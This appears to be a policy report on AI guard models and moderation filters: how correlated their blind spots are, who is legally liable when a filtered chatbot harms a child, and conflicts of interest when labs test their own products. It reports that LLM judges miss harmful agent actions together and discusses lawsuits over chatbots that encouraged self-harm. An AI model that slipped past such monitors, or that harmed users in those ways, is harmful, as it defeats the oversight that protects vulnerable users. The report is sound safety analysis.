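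In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested something closer to safety tools: general-purpose models judging actions that AI agents proposed, such as deleting a database. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their mistakes were unrelated, about six actions would have got past both judges, but 29 (5.2%) did, a correlation of about 0.43.

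All six pairings of four judges showed correlated misses, including the three that paired an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one. Misses by a set of 174 fixed text rules overlapped much less with the judges' misses. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their mistakes were independent.

Yang couldn't determine how much of the judges' overlap came from similar models and how much from difficult cases. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the defences. The rules' makers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions, so they are useful mainly against dangers that someone has already written down.

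Purpose-built guards have had less testing of this kind. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that a set of safeguards that included a guard model did not fail independently, and that much of the overlap in failures came from some cases being harder than others.

### How much moderation tools disagree

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) found wide disagreement among seven systems, which suggests that moderation tools are not nearly identical. The systems included moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API and four general-purpose models. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences for the study by combining 125 group names with hateful, neutral and positive phrases.

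On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. The systems also disagreed about harmless wording. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02.

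Mistral's general-purpose model also gave hateful sentences high scores, averaging 0.80, which could reflect a common origin. But OpenAI's moderation model often gave different scores from GPT-4o, the model it is based on, so a common origin doesn't guarantee similar scores. Hateful sentences about Christians, for example, averaged 0.81 on the moderation model and 0.59 on GPT-4o.

However, differences in scores exaggerate differences in verdicts. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags text above about 0.40, and Mistral's above about 0.63. Both would therefore flag a sentence that scores 0.5 on OpenAI's service and 0.7 on Mistral's. The test sentences also came from templates, so they are a poor test of how the services handle coded insults or messages whose meaning depends on earlier conversation.

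*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared the verdicts of three guard models using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is complete. Kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included Google's ShieldGemma. On average, Llama Guard flagged 14% of texts, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The kappa scores and flagging rates suggest that Llama Guard and WildGuard disagreed on about a tenth of the texts, and the other pairs on about a seventh.

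These findings are compatible with correlated misses. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful messages and their misses have a correlation of 0.43, the level Yang found for two judges. The guards would disagree on about 10% of harmful messages, but nearly 5% of them would get past both, about five times as many as if the misses were independent. A developer who noticed only the disagreements could easily overestimate how much a second guard would help.

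Researchers have measured substantial disagreement between guard models, and one study found that a guard and other safeguards don't fail independently. The claim that a guard misses more errors by models from its own family is an inference from general-purpose models. No published study appears to compare how well a lab's guard catches failures by the lab's own model and by other labs' models. There is also no reliable count of how many products use each guard, so nobody can say how close the market is to the five-product example.

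A developer could measure the overlap in its own product. The homework firm could collect 100 harmful answers from its own model and 100 equally serious ones from unrelated models, then run the guard on both sets. If the guard missed 30 answers from the firm's model and 10 from the others, the ratio would be 3, which would be evidence that the model and guard share blind spots. The two sets would have to be equally difficult for the comparison to be fair, and finding 100 real failures could take a small firm a long time.

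### When one shared tool is better

The best argument for a shared tool is that it may be much more accurate than the alternatives. In Waibl and colleagues' test, Qwen3Guard missed about 5% of harmful requests, OpenAI's omni-moderation 26% and ShieldGemma 2B 82%. If products were divided equally among the three, they would miss about 38% on average. If every product used Qwen3Guard, the market would be a complete monoculture, but users would see far fewer harmful messages.

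Sharing a safety tool is riskier, even if the tool misses fewer harmful messages, when a failure everywhere does much more damage than the same number of separate failures. Suppose five products can either share one tool that misses 5% of harmful messages or use five independent tools that each miss 15%. If 100,000 harmful messages are each sent to all five products, the shared tool produces 25,000 misses, compared with 75,000 for the independent tools. But 5,000 messages get through in every product with the shared tool, compared with about eight with the independent tools.

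If each miss does one unit of harm, the shared tool is better unless a message that gets through everywhere does more than about 10 units of extra harm. A violent story that upsets each child who reads it probably doesn't reach that level, but attack instructions that anyone can get from every chatbot might. The equivalent for false alarms would be a person whose messages every product rejects.

Evidence from general-purpose models also suggests that accuracy can matter more than variety in some settings. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used AI models to rank real résumés. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest models, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

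Combining several tools by majority vote can also do worse than using the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A safety system can use a different rule and block a message if any guard flags it. This catches more harmful messages than any single guard would, but it also blocks more harmless ones. Five independent guards that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages would together block about 23% of them. The homework firm would probably lose more from those interruptions than it gained from the fourth and fifth guards.

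A shared tool also lets one repair reach every product that uses it. Suppose attackers find a weakness in a tool that five products use, and its supplier fixes it in three days. The products are exposed for a combined 15 days. If a tool used by only one product had a similar weakness, and its smaller supplier took 20 days to fix it, that product would be exposed for 20 days. For a single weakness like this, sharing reduces total exposure if the shared supplier is more than five times as fast as the smaller one. The advantage shrinks if the shared tool's popularity attracts more attackers.

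An update that makes the tool worse also reaches every customer, so a shared hosted service is safest when its supplier tests updates widely and lets customers return to an earlier version.

Downloaded guards don't offer the same advantage. If thousands of products run copies of Llama Guard 4, they share its weaknesses, but Meta can't repair those copies remotely, so each developer would have to install a new version, if Meta released one. Attackers can also practise on their own copy without alerting anyone. The case for many products sharing one guard is weaker for an ageing downloadable guard than for a well-maintained hosted service.

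A firm that wants a second check may do better with a different kind of tool than with another AI model. Yang compared adding fixed rules to a group of three AI judges with adding a fourth judge. When referrals to a human counted as misses, the rules caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions, while a fourth judge caught at most 13 more. When referrals counted as catches, three of the four groups missed only five harmful actions each. The rules caught three of those five, and a fourth judge caught none. In the remaining group, the rules caught 22 more and the fourth judge 21. A pack of extra rules made the rule set more accurate on its own but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. Before paying for a second guard, the homework firm could run a similar test by trying the guard only on the harmful messages that its existing system has let through.

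## Who is liable when a protected product does harm

Some harmful answers will get past any product's guards, and one may eventually hurt somebody. One of the four claims this report tests is that labs' safety tools move liability for such harm onto developers. Responsibility can move by contract, which determines how companies share a loss, or by law, which determines whom an injured person can sue. It can also move in public opinion, since people may blame a company that no court would hold liable.

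Suppose a twelve-year-old tells the homework chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, and it encourages her. She is injured, and her family sues. In the first case, the firm checked the chatbot's answers with a free filter from OpenAI, which also supplied the model, but the filter missed this one. In the second, the firm had never switched the filter on. The table gives the likely position in each case under US law and OpenAI's published terms.

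| Question | Filter on, but it missed the answer | Filter never switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Does OpenAI's indemnity for answers cover the injury? | No | No |
| Could the firm lose its cover against copyright claims? | Less likely | More likely |
| How strong is a negligence claim against the firm? | Weaker, unless the firm set the filter up badly or ignored warnings | Stronger, if the filter would probably have stopped the answer |
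| Can the family blame the filter? | Possibly, if it was defective | No |
| Can the family sue the lab over its model? | Possibly | Possibly, but the lab will point to the missing filter |
| Whom is the public likely to blame? | Both companies | Mainly the firm |

### What the contracts cover

An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's legal losses, usually subject to conditions. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, OpenAI promises to indemnify API customers against claims that an answer infringes intellectual property, such as copyright, but makes no such promise about injuries. The homework firm would therefore have to pay for the family's lawsuit itself, whether or not it had used the filter.

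The filter matters more if a publisher sues over a copied poem. OpenAI's promise lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". A firm that requests moderation scores but shows flagged answers anyway may have "ignored" a feature. The firm could argue that a violence score isn't "relevant" to copyright, and the terms don't settle the question.

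Another exception covers answers "modified, transformed, or used in combination with products or services not provided by" OpenAI. If Amazon's Guardrails masks a personal detail in an OpenAI answer, it has modified that answer. Read literally, the exception means a developer could lose its copyright cover by adding a competitor's safety tool, which is one way to avoid shared blind spots. A court might instead apply the exception only where the change caused the infringement.

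Other clauses leave risk with the developer. OpenAI offers early versions of its services "as-is" and without indemnity, so a firm that adopts a safety feature while it is still being trialled does so at its own risk. People who build customised versions of ChatGPT are "solely responsible", as between themselves and OpenAI, for output based on their instructions. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". Leaving out the optional moderation API probably doesn't break that rule, but stripping protections from a hosted model would.

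Google and Anthropic made their own copyright promises to business customers in 2023. Google's promise excluded customers who set out to infringe, and Google expected other customers to use tools such as its source citations.

Some labs also require developers to pass terms on to their users. Black Forest Labs makes image models that Microsoft rents out, and Microsoft's model-specific terms require developers to bind their users to an agreement that protects Black Forest Labs. Developers may not notice when such terms change. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), Microsoft moved them in June from its main product terms, where a monthly log records every change, to a documentation page that it can edit at any time.

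All these clauses divide losses between companies. They don't stop the injured pupil from suing either company, because she never agreed to them.

### A filter as the price of cover

Microsoft most explicitly ties legal protection to the use of its safety tools. In a description of its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft (2024) promised to defend business customers and pay any judgment or settlement, "as long as the customer has used the guardrails and content filters". That condition still applied in June 2026, according to SAMexpert, a Microsoft licensing consultancy.

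Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* gives the details, in a version whose latest requirements took effect in May 2024. A firm that builds a writing assistant on Microsoft's OpenAI service has to do four things:

- Instruct the model not to infringe copyright.
- Test the product for copied material, deal with any significant problem and keep the report.
- Set two filters to block, one for known copyrighted text and one for jailbreaks.
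- Prove that it did all this when it makes a claim.

The commitment also doesn't cover text that the filter flags as copied after the product has already displayed it. A chatbot that shows words as the model writes them can therefore lose cover for the answers most likely to lead to a claim. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concluded that few customers would meet the conditions.

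None of the four requirements involves the filters for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. A developer could switch off as many of those filters as Microsoft permits and still keep its copyright cover. It could also lose that cover with every filter running if it had no test report. So while the commitment gives developers a reason to protect copyright owners, it gives them no extra reason to protect vulnerable users, such as a distressed child.

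A condition like this can lead a firm to choose a worse filter to get the legal cover. Suppose a firm is choosing a jailbreak filter, and any filter costs it $300 a year in fees and false alarms. Microsoft's would prevent $100 of losses a year and a competitor's would prevent $350, so the firm would normally buy the competitor's and come out $50 ahead. But if copyright cover is worth $500 a year and requires Microsoft's filter, that filter leaves the firm $300 ahead. Running both would leave it $275 ahead if together they prevented $375 of losses, so the firm does best with Microsoft's alone.

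Insurers reasonably set similar conditions, such as requiring door locks in a home they cover for burglary. But a home insurer usually accepts any maker's locks if they meet a standard, whereas Microsoft requires its own filters. Similarly, SAMexpert reports that customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, lose cover for that model's output unless it runs in Microsoft's OpenAI service with the required protections.

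### Negligence and cheap precautions

The family's simplest claim against the firm is negligence. They would have to show that the firm owed the pupil a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with the Hand formula, which Judge Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if its burden (B) is less than the reduction in the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose OpenAI's free filter would cost the firm $2,000 a year in programming time and interrupted lessons, and would cut the yearly chance of a $1 million injury from 1% to 0.5%. The filter would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year, more than it costs, so leaving it out looks careless. If it cost $10,000 a year, leaving it out would look reasonable.

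A lab that gives away a filter can raise the standard of care the law expects of developers. This is the clearest way safety tools shift liability, and it requires no contract. The higher standard can apply even to a developer who has never heard of the filter, because courts ask what a reasonable firm would have done.

A free tool can still be expensive to use. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, a reviewer needed about 98 hours a month to check the flags. At $50 an hour, that is nearly $59,000 a year, far more than the $5,000 of harm prevented here. The firm might reasonably decline to review every flag, but it would find it harder to justify not blocking the worst answers automatically.

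The family must also show that the missing filter made a difference, which in a civil case usually means that it would more likely than not have stopped the answer. In Waibl and colleagues' test, OpenAI's omni-moderation caught about 70% of harmful answers, which would help the family. ShieldGemma 2B caught only 18%, and a firm that left it out could argue, based on that average, that the injury would probably have happened anyway.

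Running the actual answer through the filter gives lawyers better evidence than an average does. They need the version that was available on the day of the injury, so one side may lose its best evidence if the supplier has since changed or withdrawn the tool.

If the filter was on, the firm can say that it took a common precaution. The family will then ask whether the firm chose a sensible threshold and knew how often the tool misses this kind of answer. OpenAI publishes the tool's accuracy by category in an information sheet, which also says the tool exists to "help developers protect their users". These figures make it harder for a developer to claim surprise at a miss. They also help OpenAI argue that it gave fair warning.

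A filter's flags can also be evidence of what a company knew. If the filter flagged the pupil's first message and the firm did nothing, the record would show that the firm had a warning before the harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a case over a university shooting, arguing that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Logged flags would make it harder for any company to say it couldn't have known, though lawyers could dispute whether an automated score that nobody read counts as knowledge.

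Ignored warnings look worse in court than no warnings at all, so a small firm has a reason not to run a filter whose warnings it can't handle. Negligence law partly corrects this incentive, because choosing not to check for problems can itself be careless.

### Defective products and component makers

The family could also argue that the chatbot was a defective product. In a product liability claim, they would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the firm was careless. US courts use two main tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

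Under the second test, an obvious candidate for the alternative design is the same product with the missing filter added. The firm could hardly call that impractical when the lab offers the filter free, in the same developer guide as the model.

The lab's position depends on the rules for component makers. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, makes the seller of a component liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into the product and the combination was defective. A company that sells sound steel isn't liable for a badly designed ladder unless its engineers helped design the ladder.

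The family would need to show that the filter missed the harmful answer because of a flaw that a reasonable design would have avoided. The miss alone wouldn't make the filter defective, just as a passenger's injury doesn't by itself make a seat belt defective. The family might point out that the best guards in Waibl and colleagues' test caught about 95% of harmful answers. OpenAI could reply that it had published the tool's limits and that the firm was free to choose another tool.

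The rule about taking part in the design gives labs a reason to work less closely with developers. A lab that publishes a filter and some documentation has probably not helped to design the homework chatbot, but a lab whose staff helped the firm choose thresholds for twelve-year-olds might have. The closer help is likely to protect pupils better, but it also exposes the lab to more legal risk.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

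Two lawsuits have begun to test these theories. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind the companion chatbot Character.AI, the company's two founders, and their former employer, Google, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design.

Tech Justice Law, a legal group on the mother's side, emphasised that the judge kept both founders of Character.AI in the case. The judge also found that the mother had adequately alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant assistance and knew of the dangers, and let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided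 whether the allegations were true.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* reports that, according to court filings, OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages in his conversations for self-harm but never ended a session or alerted anyone. The flags may hurt OpenAI in this case because it built both the filter and the chatbot.

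The case had not reached a verdict by early December 2026. In January, a San Francisco judge grouped it with similar suits to be handled in one court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that they would wait until a trial judge was assigned. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still pressing their claims in San Francisco.

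In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed further complaints against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The private suits included Tech Justice Law's case over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). A related federal case is also going ahead. A judge refused to pause it in April, because the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all its claims (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026).

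Neither *Garcia* nor *Raine* settles the question about the homework chatbot. OpenAI and Character.AI each supplied its own chatbot directly to users, so neither could blame a separate developer. Google's position in *Garcia* was closer to that of a lab that supplies a developer, but its alleged ties to Character.AI went well beyond providing a standard tool.

### European law

The homework firm would face different rules in the EU. The AI Act regulates companies in advance but doesn't award damages to injured people. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that the Act requires labs to give information and documentation about general-purpose models to certain firms that use them, and to test the models that pose systemic risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2,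 2026, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). About three weeks after that date, the Commission began asking labs how they were complying.

The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, including those that evaluate students' learning. A chatbot that grades homework may count as high-risk, though one that only explains it probably does not. The maker of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its component suppliers on what information and help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. A developer who builds on a free guard may therefore be entitled to less information about it than a developer who pays for one.

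The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for products placed on the EU market after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. EU countries must write the new directive into national law by that date. If a country is late, its courts could be unsure for a while how to apply it.

Four of the new rules matter for safety tools:

- Software counts as a product, and harm includes medically recognised damage to a person's psychological health.
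- The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either.
- When a product exists to prevent damage, a court judging whether it is defective must consider any failure to do so.
- No contract can remove or limit the injured person's rights.

The third rule could apply to a moderation service, given how OpenAI describes the service's purpose. The court must also consider what safety people are entitled to expect, so not every miss is a defect. But the rule gives the family a more direct argument against the filter's maker than they would have in the United States. The directive may not cover a downloadable guard, because it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The courts would have to decide whether a lab acts commercially when it gives away a guard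 that could help it sell models.

The directive still requires the family to prove a defect, though judges can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, but the Commission withdrew it. In Jahangir's interviews, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law.

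National courts have also been reluctant to accept warnings as a substitute for accuracy. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. Google had argued that users can check the results themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". By the same reasoning, the homework firm would probably be liable for what its chatbot tells pupils, even though a lab's model generated the words.

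### Whom the public blames

Public blame falls on companies that people recognise. PIRG named both FoloToy and OpenAI in its report on the Kumma teddy bear. When OpenAI suspended FoloToy, it also told the public that it held FoloToy responsible.

If the homework firm had the filter on, it can say that it used the lab's own safeguard, and the lab shares some of the embarrassment. If the filter was off, the lab can say that the firm declined free protection. OpenAI could make the same argument about its teen-safety policies. But it called them a "meaningful safety floor" rather than the full protection it gives its own products, so a critic could ask why developers' young users should get less.

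Who the public blames when a protected product does harm has some effect on a lab's finances as well as its reputation. A lab that expects to share the blame has more reason to improve its filter or make it harder to turn off than one that expects developers to take all the blame. Beyond individual news stories, there is little evidence about whether the public blames the lab as well as the developer.

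### When the developer can't pay

Liability deters developers only if they have assets to lose. A firm too poor to pay for the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof. The economist Steven Shavell described this problem in 1986, and it especially affects small developers.

Suppose a careless answer could cause $10 million of harm and the homework firm has assets of $200,000. A precaution that costs $5,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking. But the firm can't lose more than $200,000, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $1,000 a year, and it doesn't spend the $5,000.

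A free tool helps here even if liability doesn't, because it lowers the price of a precaution for firms that have little to fear from lawsuits. If the lab's filter gave the same protection and took only $500 of the firm's time to install, the firm would install it to save $1,000. The example also shows a weakness in Tsoy's model, in which developers bear the accident costs and so will pay the lab more for a safer AI model. A firm that bears 2% of the harm will pay very little extra.

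The money to pay damages can disappear quickly. Kahn (2026) noted in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Futurism reported that month that investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. If selling all of such a company's assets raised $30 million, and ten families had each won $10 million from it, the sale would cover less than a third of their claims, even with no other creditors to pay first.

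Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why the mother in *Garcia* would want Google in the case. It is an imperfect example of a lab escaping blame while a small customer takes it, because Character.AI was partly a lab itself and trained its own models as well as running the product. There is also no proof that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

The usual remedies are compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, and liability for a richer company higher in the supply chain. Suppose a court finds the homework firm 70% responsible for the $10 million injury and the lab 30%. If each is liable only for its own share, the lab pays $3 million and the firm pays the $200,000 it has, leaving the pupil with less than a third of her loss. If the pupil can claim the whole sum from either, the lab pays the remaining $9.8 million.

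A lab that had to pay for harm done by its customers' products would take more interest in their filters. It might refuse to serve a children's product without a filter, charge risky customers more, or stop selling to small firms. The last response would protect the lab and might reduce harm, but it would keep small developers with good products out of the market.

### Duties on labs, developers or both

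Lawmakers can also place duties on companies before anybody is hurt. Williams and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with developers who modify a lab's model, either by retraining it or by building software around it. Their paper covers the EU and the UK, and leaves out developers who use a model without modifying it.

| Approach | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on labs | They have money and expertise, and can build in safeguards or limit risky changes | They can't foresee every use, and may become too restrictive |
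| Duties on developers | Their changes can weaken a model's protections, sometimes by accident | They are numerous and varied, may lack information about the model, and small firms would feel the burden most |
| Existing liability law, better explained, and voluntary guidance | It adds few new burdens | It may not be enough |

Williams and colleagues expect that labs will need to have duties, including some duty to limit the risks from later modifications. They also recommend voluntary guidance for both labs and developers, and say governments should monitor developers and be ready to regulate the few who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. The developer of a homework chatbot would rarely be in that group, since the risks they discuss include cyberattacks and biological weapons.

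For everyday harms, it makes more sense to give each duty to the company that can carry it out cheaply. Only the lab can say how often its filter misses messages about self-harm, or keep an old version running while customers test a new one. The developer knows, for example, that its users are twelve years old, and it decides who gets an alert at midnight. If only labs had duties, nobody would be responsible for that alert. Putting duties on developers alone would leave out the tasks that only labs can do and, as Laufer and colleagues' model suggests, could even lead labs to do less.

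Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by a group of US senators to hold both the companies that make advanced models and those who use them civilly and criminally liable for misuse.

### Strict liability

In the autumn of 2026, many people argued for strict liability, a simpler rule that makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care and intended no harm. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injury the tiger causes, whatever precautions the owner took. Product liability is strict in a narrower sense, since the injured person still has to prove a defect.

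Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that such a rule would move risk from the public to the companies hoping to profit from AI. It would also spare families from having to prove what went wrong inside a model that even its makers don't fully understand.

Economists also argue that liability rules affect whether a company should offer a risky product at all. Suppose a companion app makes $15,000 a year in profit but causes $20,000 a year in expected harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence law, a maker that takes those precautions owes nothing and keeps selling. Under strict liability, it would lose $5,000 a year and withdraw the app. That is a good result unless the app is worth at least $5,000 a year more to its users than they pay for it.

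Strict liability would also mean that a developer could no longer use a filter as a legal defence. The homework firm would owe the same damages whether the filter had been on or off, so it would choose a filter only for the harm it prevents. A developer would gain nothing by installing a poor filter to look responsible.

One of three objections Kahn reports is that strict liability might not work, because a firm that can't pay $10 million under negligence law can't pay it under a stricter rule either. The rule would have to extend to labs or come with compulsory insurance.

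It could also curtail open-source AI. A lab that publishes a model's weights can't see who uses them or withdraw them from a reckless developer, and it earns nothing from each use. If it had to pay for every resulting injury, it might stop publishing. Labs might also stop offering free guards. Suppose a lab were strictly liable for misses by its moderation API, and one check in a billion led to a $1 million claim. Each check would then cost the lab a tenth of a cent in expected damages. The homework firm's 200,000 checks a month would cost the lab $200, more than four times what Amazon charges for its content filters.

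A lab's incentive to supply filters therefore depends on the details of the liability rule. A lab that is liable for harm done by its model has a reason to give developers good filters and require their use. But liability for harm that its filter fails to stop gives it a reason to withdraw the free filter or charge for it. A law could avoid the second outcome by making labs strictly liable for their models, but liable for filters only when those are defective or the lab misstates their accuracy.

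Strict liability might also push labs into their customers' markets. A lab that must pay for a toymaker's mistakes may prefer to make the toy itself, so that it controls the instructions, the age checks and the filter. Children might be safer, but independent developers would lose business to a supplier they depend on.

In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) rejects the claim, made by some supporters of liability, that it can replace regulation. He wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but thinks liability is pointless without suitable rules. The pupil's case supports part of his argument. A lawsuit can compensate her family years later, if anyone can pay, whereas a rule requiring makers of children's products to test their filters could find the fault before she uses the product.

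## Sellers that test their own products or sell defences against them

A rule that requires testing does little good if the test is biased, and the company that owns the test may also sell the product being tested. Accountants call this conflict of interest self-review. A company has a separate conflict, demand creation, when it sells customers a defence against a danger it adds to.

An AI lab that tests its own safety tools may give developers a false idea of how well protected they are. A lab that sells both safety tools and the models they guard against creates demand for the tools, even if it tests them honestly.

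A lab can have both conflicts at once. Anthropic sells both models that write code and a scanner that checks code for security holes. A customer who buys both relies on Anthropic to check its own model's work, and security holes left by the model give the customer a reason to buy more scanning.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo, the test kit mentioned earlier, sends an application hostile prompts and records its responses. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo say they founded the company in 2024 to give developers a simple, systematic way to test AI applications. They soon found that the need to test for attacks and other risks was the main obstacle to launching AI products, particularly at large firms. By March 2026, the company had 23 employees, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, and 130,000 were using it each month.

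OpenAI (2026) announced on March 9 that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. Frontier would then test agents automatically for weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks and misuse of tools. It would also produce records to help firms meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations". A firm could therefore get its model, platform, safety tests and test records from one supplier.

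OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders both promised to continue the open-source project. The founders added that Promptfoo would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". Neither announcement gives an end date for these promises or describes any outside check on how OpenAI chooses the tests.

Open-source code gives users some protection, because they can read the tests and keep a copy from before the purchase. But that copy becomes outdated as attackers invent new prompts, just as a downloaded guard does. OpenAI could also keep the promise but put its best new tests into Frontier first. Users can judge whether the tool remains neutral by watching its licence, how soon it supports rivals' new models, and whether new tests reach the free version.

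The conflict of interest hardly matters for much everyday testing. If the homework firm tests whether its chatbot writes pupils' essays for them, OpenAI gains nothing by hiding the result. The conflict matters when the firm uses the results to choose between OpenAI's model and a competitor's, or shows them to a school as evidence of safety.

### How to detect a biased test

A test can favour its owner's models even if nobody rigs it. OpenAI's safety staff might train a model to resist the attacks they know best, which would be the ones in their own test kit. The model's score would then rise faster than its real resistance to attack.

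The table lists ways in which bias could enter a lab's test kit and how an outsider could look for it.

| Part of the test | Possible bias | Check by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of attacks | The lab has already trained its models to resist them | Write new attacks of the same kind and see whose scores fall most |
| Automatic grader | It misses failures by models from its own family | Have people grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them |
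| Weighting of failures | Rivals' typical failures count for more | Recalculate the scores with equal weights |
| Set-up of rival models | The kit runs them with old or unsuitable settings | Repeat the test with the rivals' recommended settings |
| Updates | Changes raise the owner's scores | Run the old and new versions on the same saved answers |

A kit that sends thousands of prompts needs software to grade the responses, and that grader is often another AI model. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A grader built on an OpenAI model might therefore score OpenAI's chatbots too generously, even if its makers wanted it to be fair.

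Suppose a researcher collects 500 answers from OpenAI's models and 500 from rivals' models. People who don't know which models wrote the answers judge 100 in each set to be harmful, so the true failure rate is 20% for both. The kit's grader catches 70 of the harmful answers from OpenAI's models and 90 of those from rivals, with no false alarms. The measured failure rates would be 14% and 18%, and a buyer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models were safer. If the grader were equally likely to catch harmful answers from either set, a gap as large as the one between 70 and 90 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts.

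The gap still wouldn't prove favouritism, because the harmful answers from OpenAI's models might be harder to recognise. The researcher could repeat the exercise with a grader from another lab. If the gap reversed, the cause would probably be the grader.

### Who pays the other testers

Buyers can turn to outside testers, but these also need to make money. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes a growing industry in which labs pay the auditors who evaluate them. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that it will do this whether or not its competitors do.

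Evaluators under contract to a lab can examine its models before release, which a researcher with an ordinary account can't do. But they may worry about losing the contract. An evaluator that earns $4 million of its $5 million income from one lab risks 80% of its income by writing a harsh report on that lab. If ten labs each paid it $500,000, it would risk 10%. Labs could reduce this conflict of interest further by paying into a shared fund that assigns the evaluators, and by giving up any right to block publication of the findings.

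| Tester | Interest that could affect results | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, using Promptfoo | Sells some of the models tested | Can fix what it finds | Reviews its own products |
| Evaluators hired by labs | Want the next contract | See unreleased models | May soften their findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | Answers to a government | Has no product to sell | Needs a lab's cooperation to test unreleased models |
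| Waibl and colleagues | None works for a company that sells guards | Compared 33 systems on the same material | Included few harmless messages |

If Promptfoo's results differed greatly from those of an outside test on similar tasks, that would be a better reason to investigate than a good score for OpenAI's models alone, since the models might deserve it. The homework firm would still have to write its own tests for how its chatbot responds to a child who wants to hurt herself, because neither result would show that.

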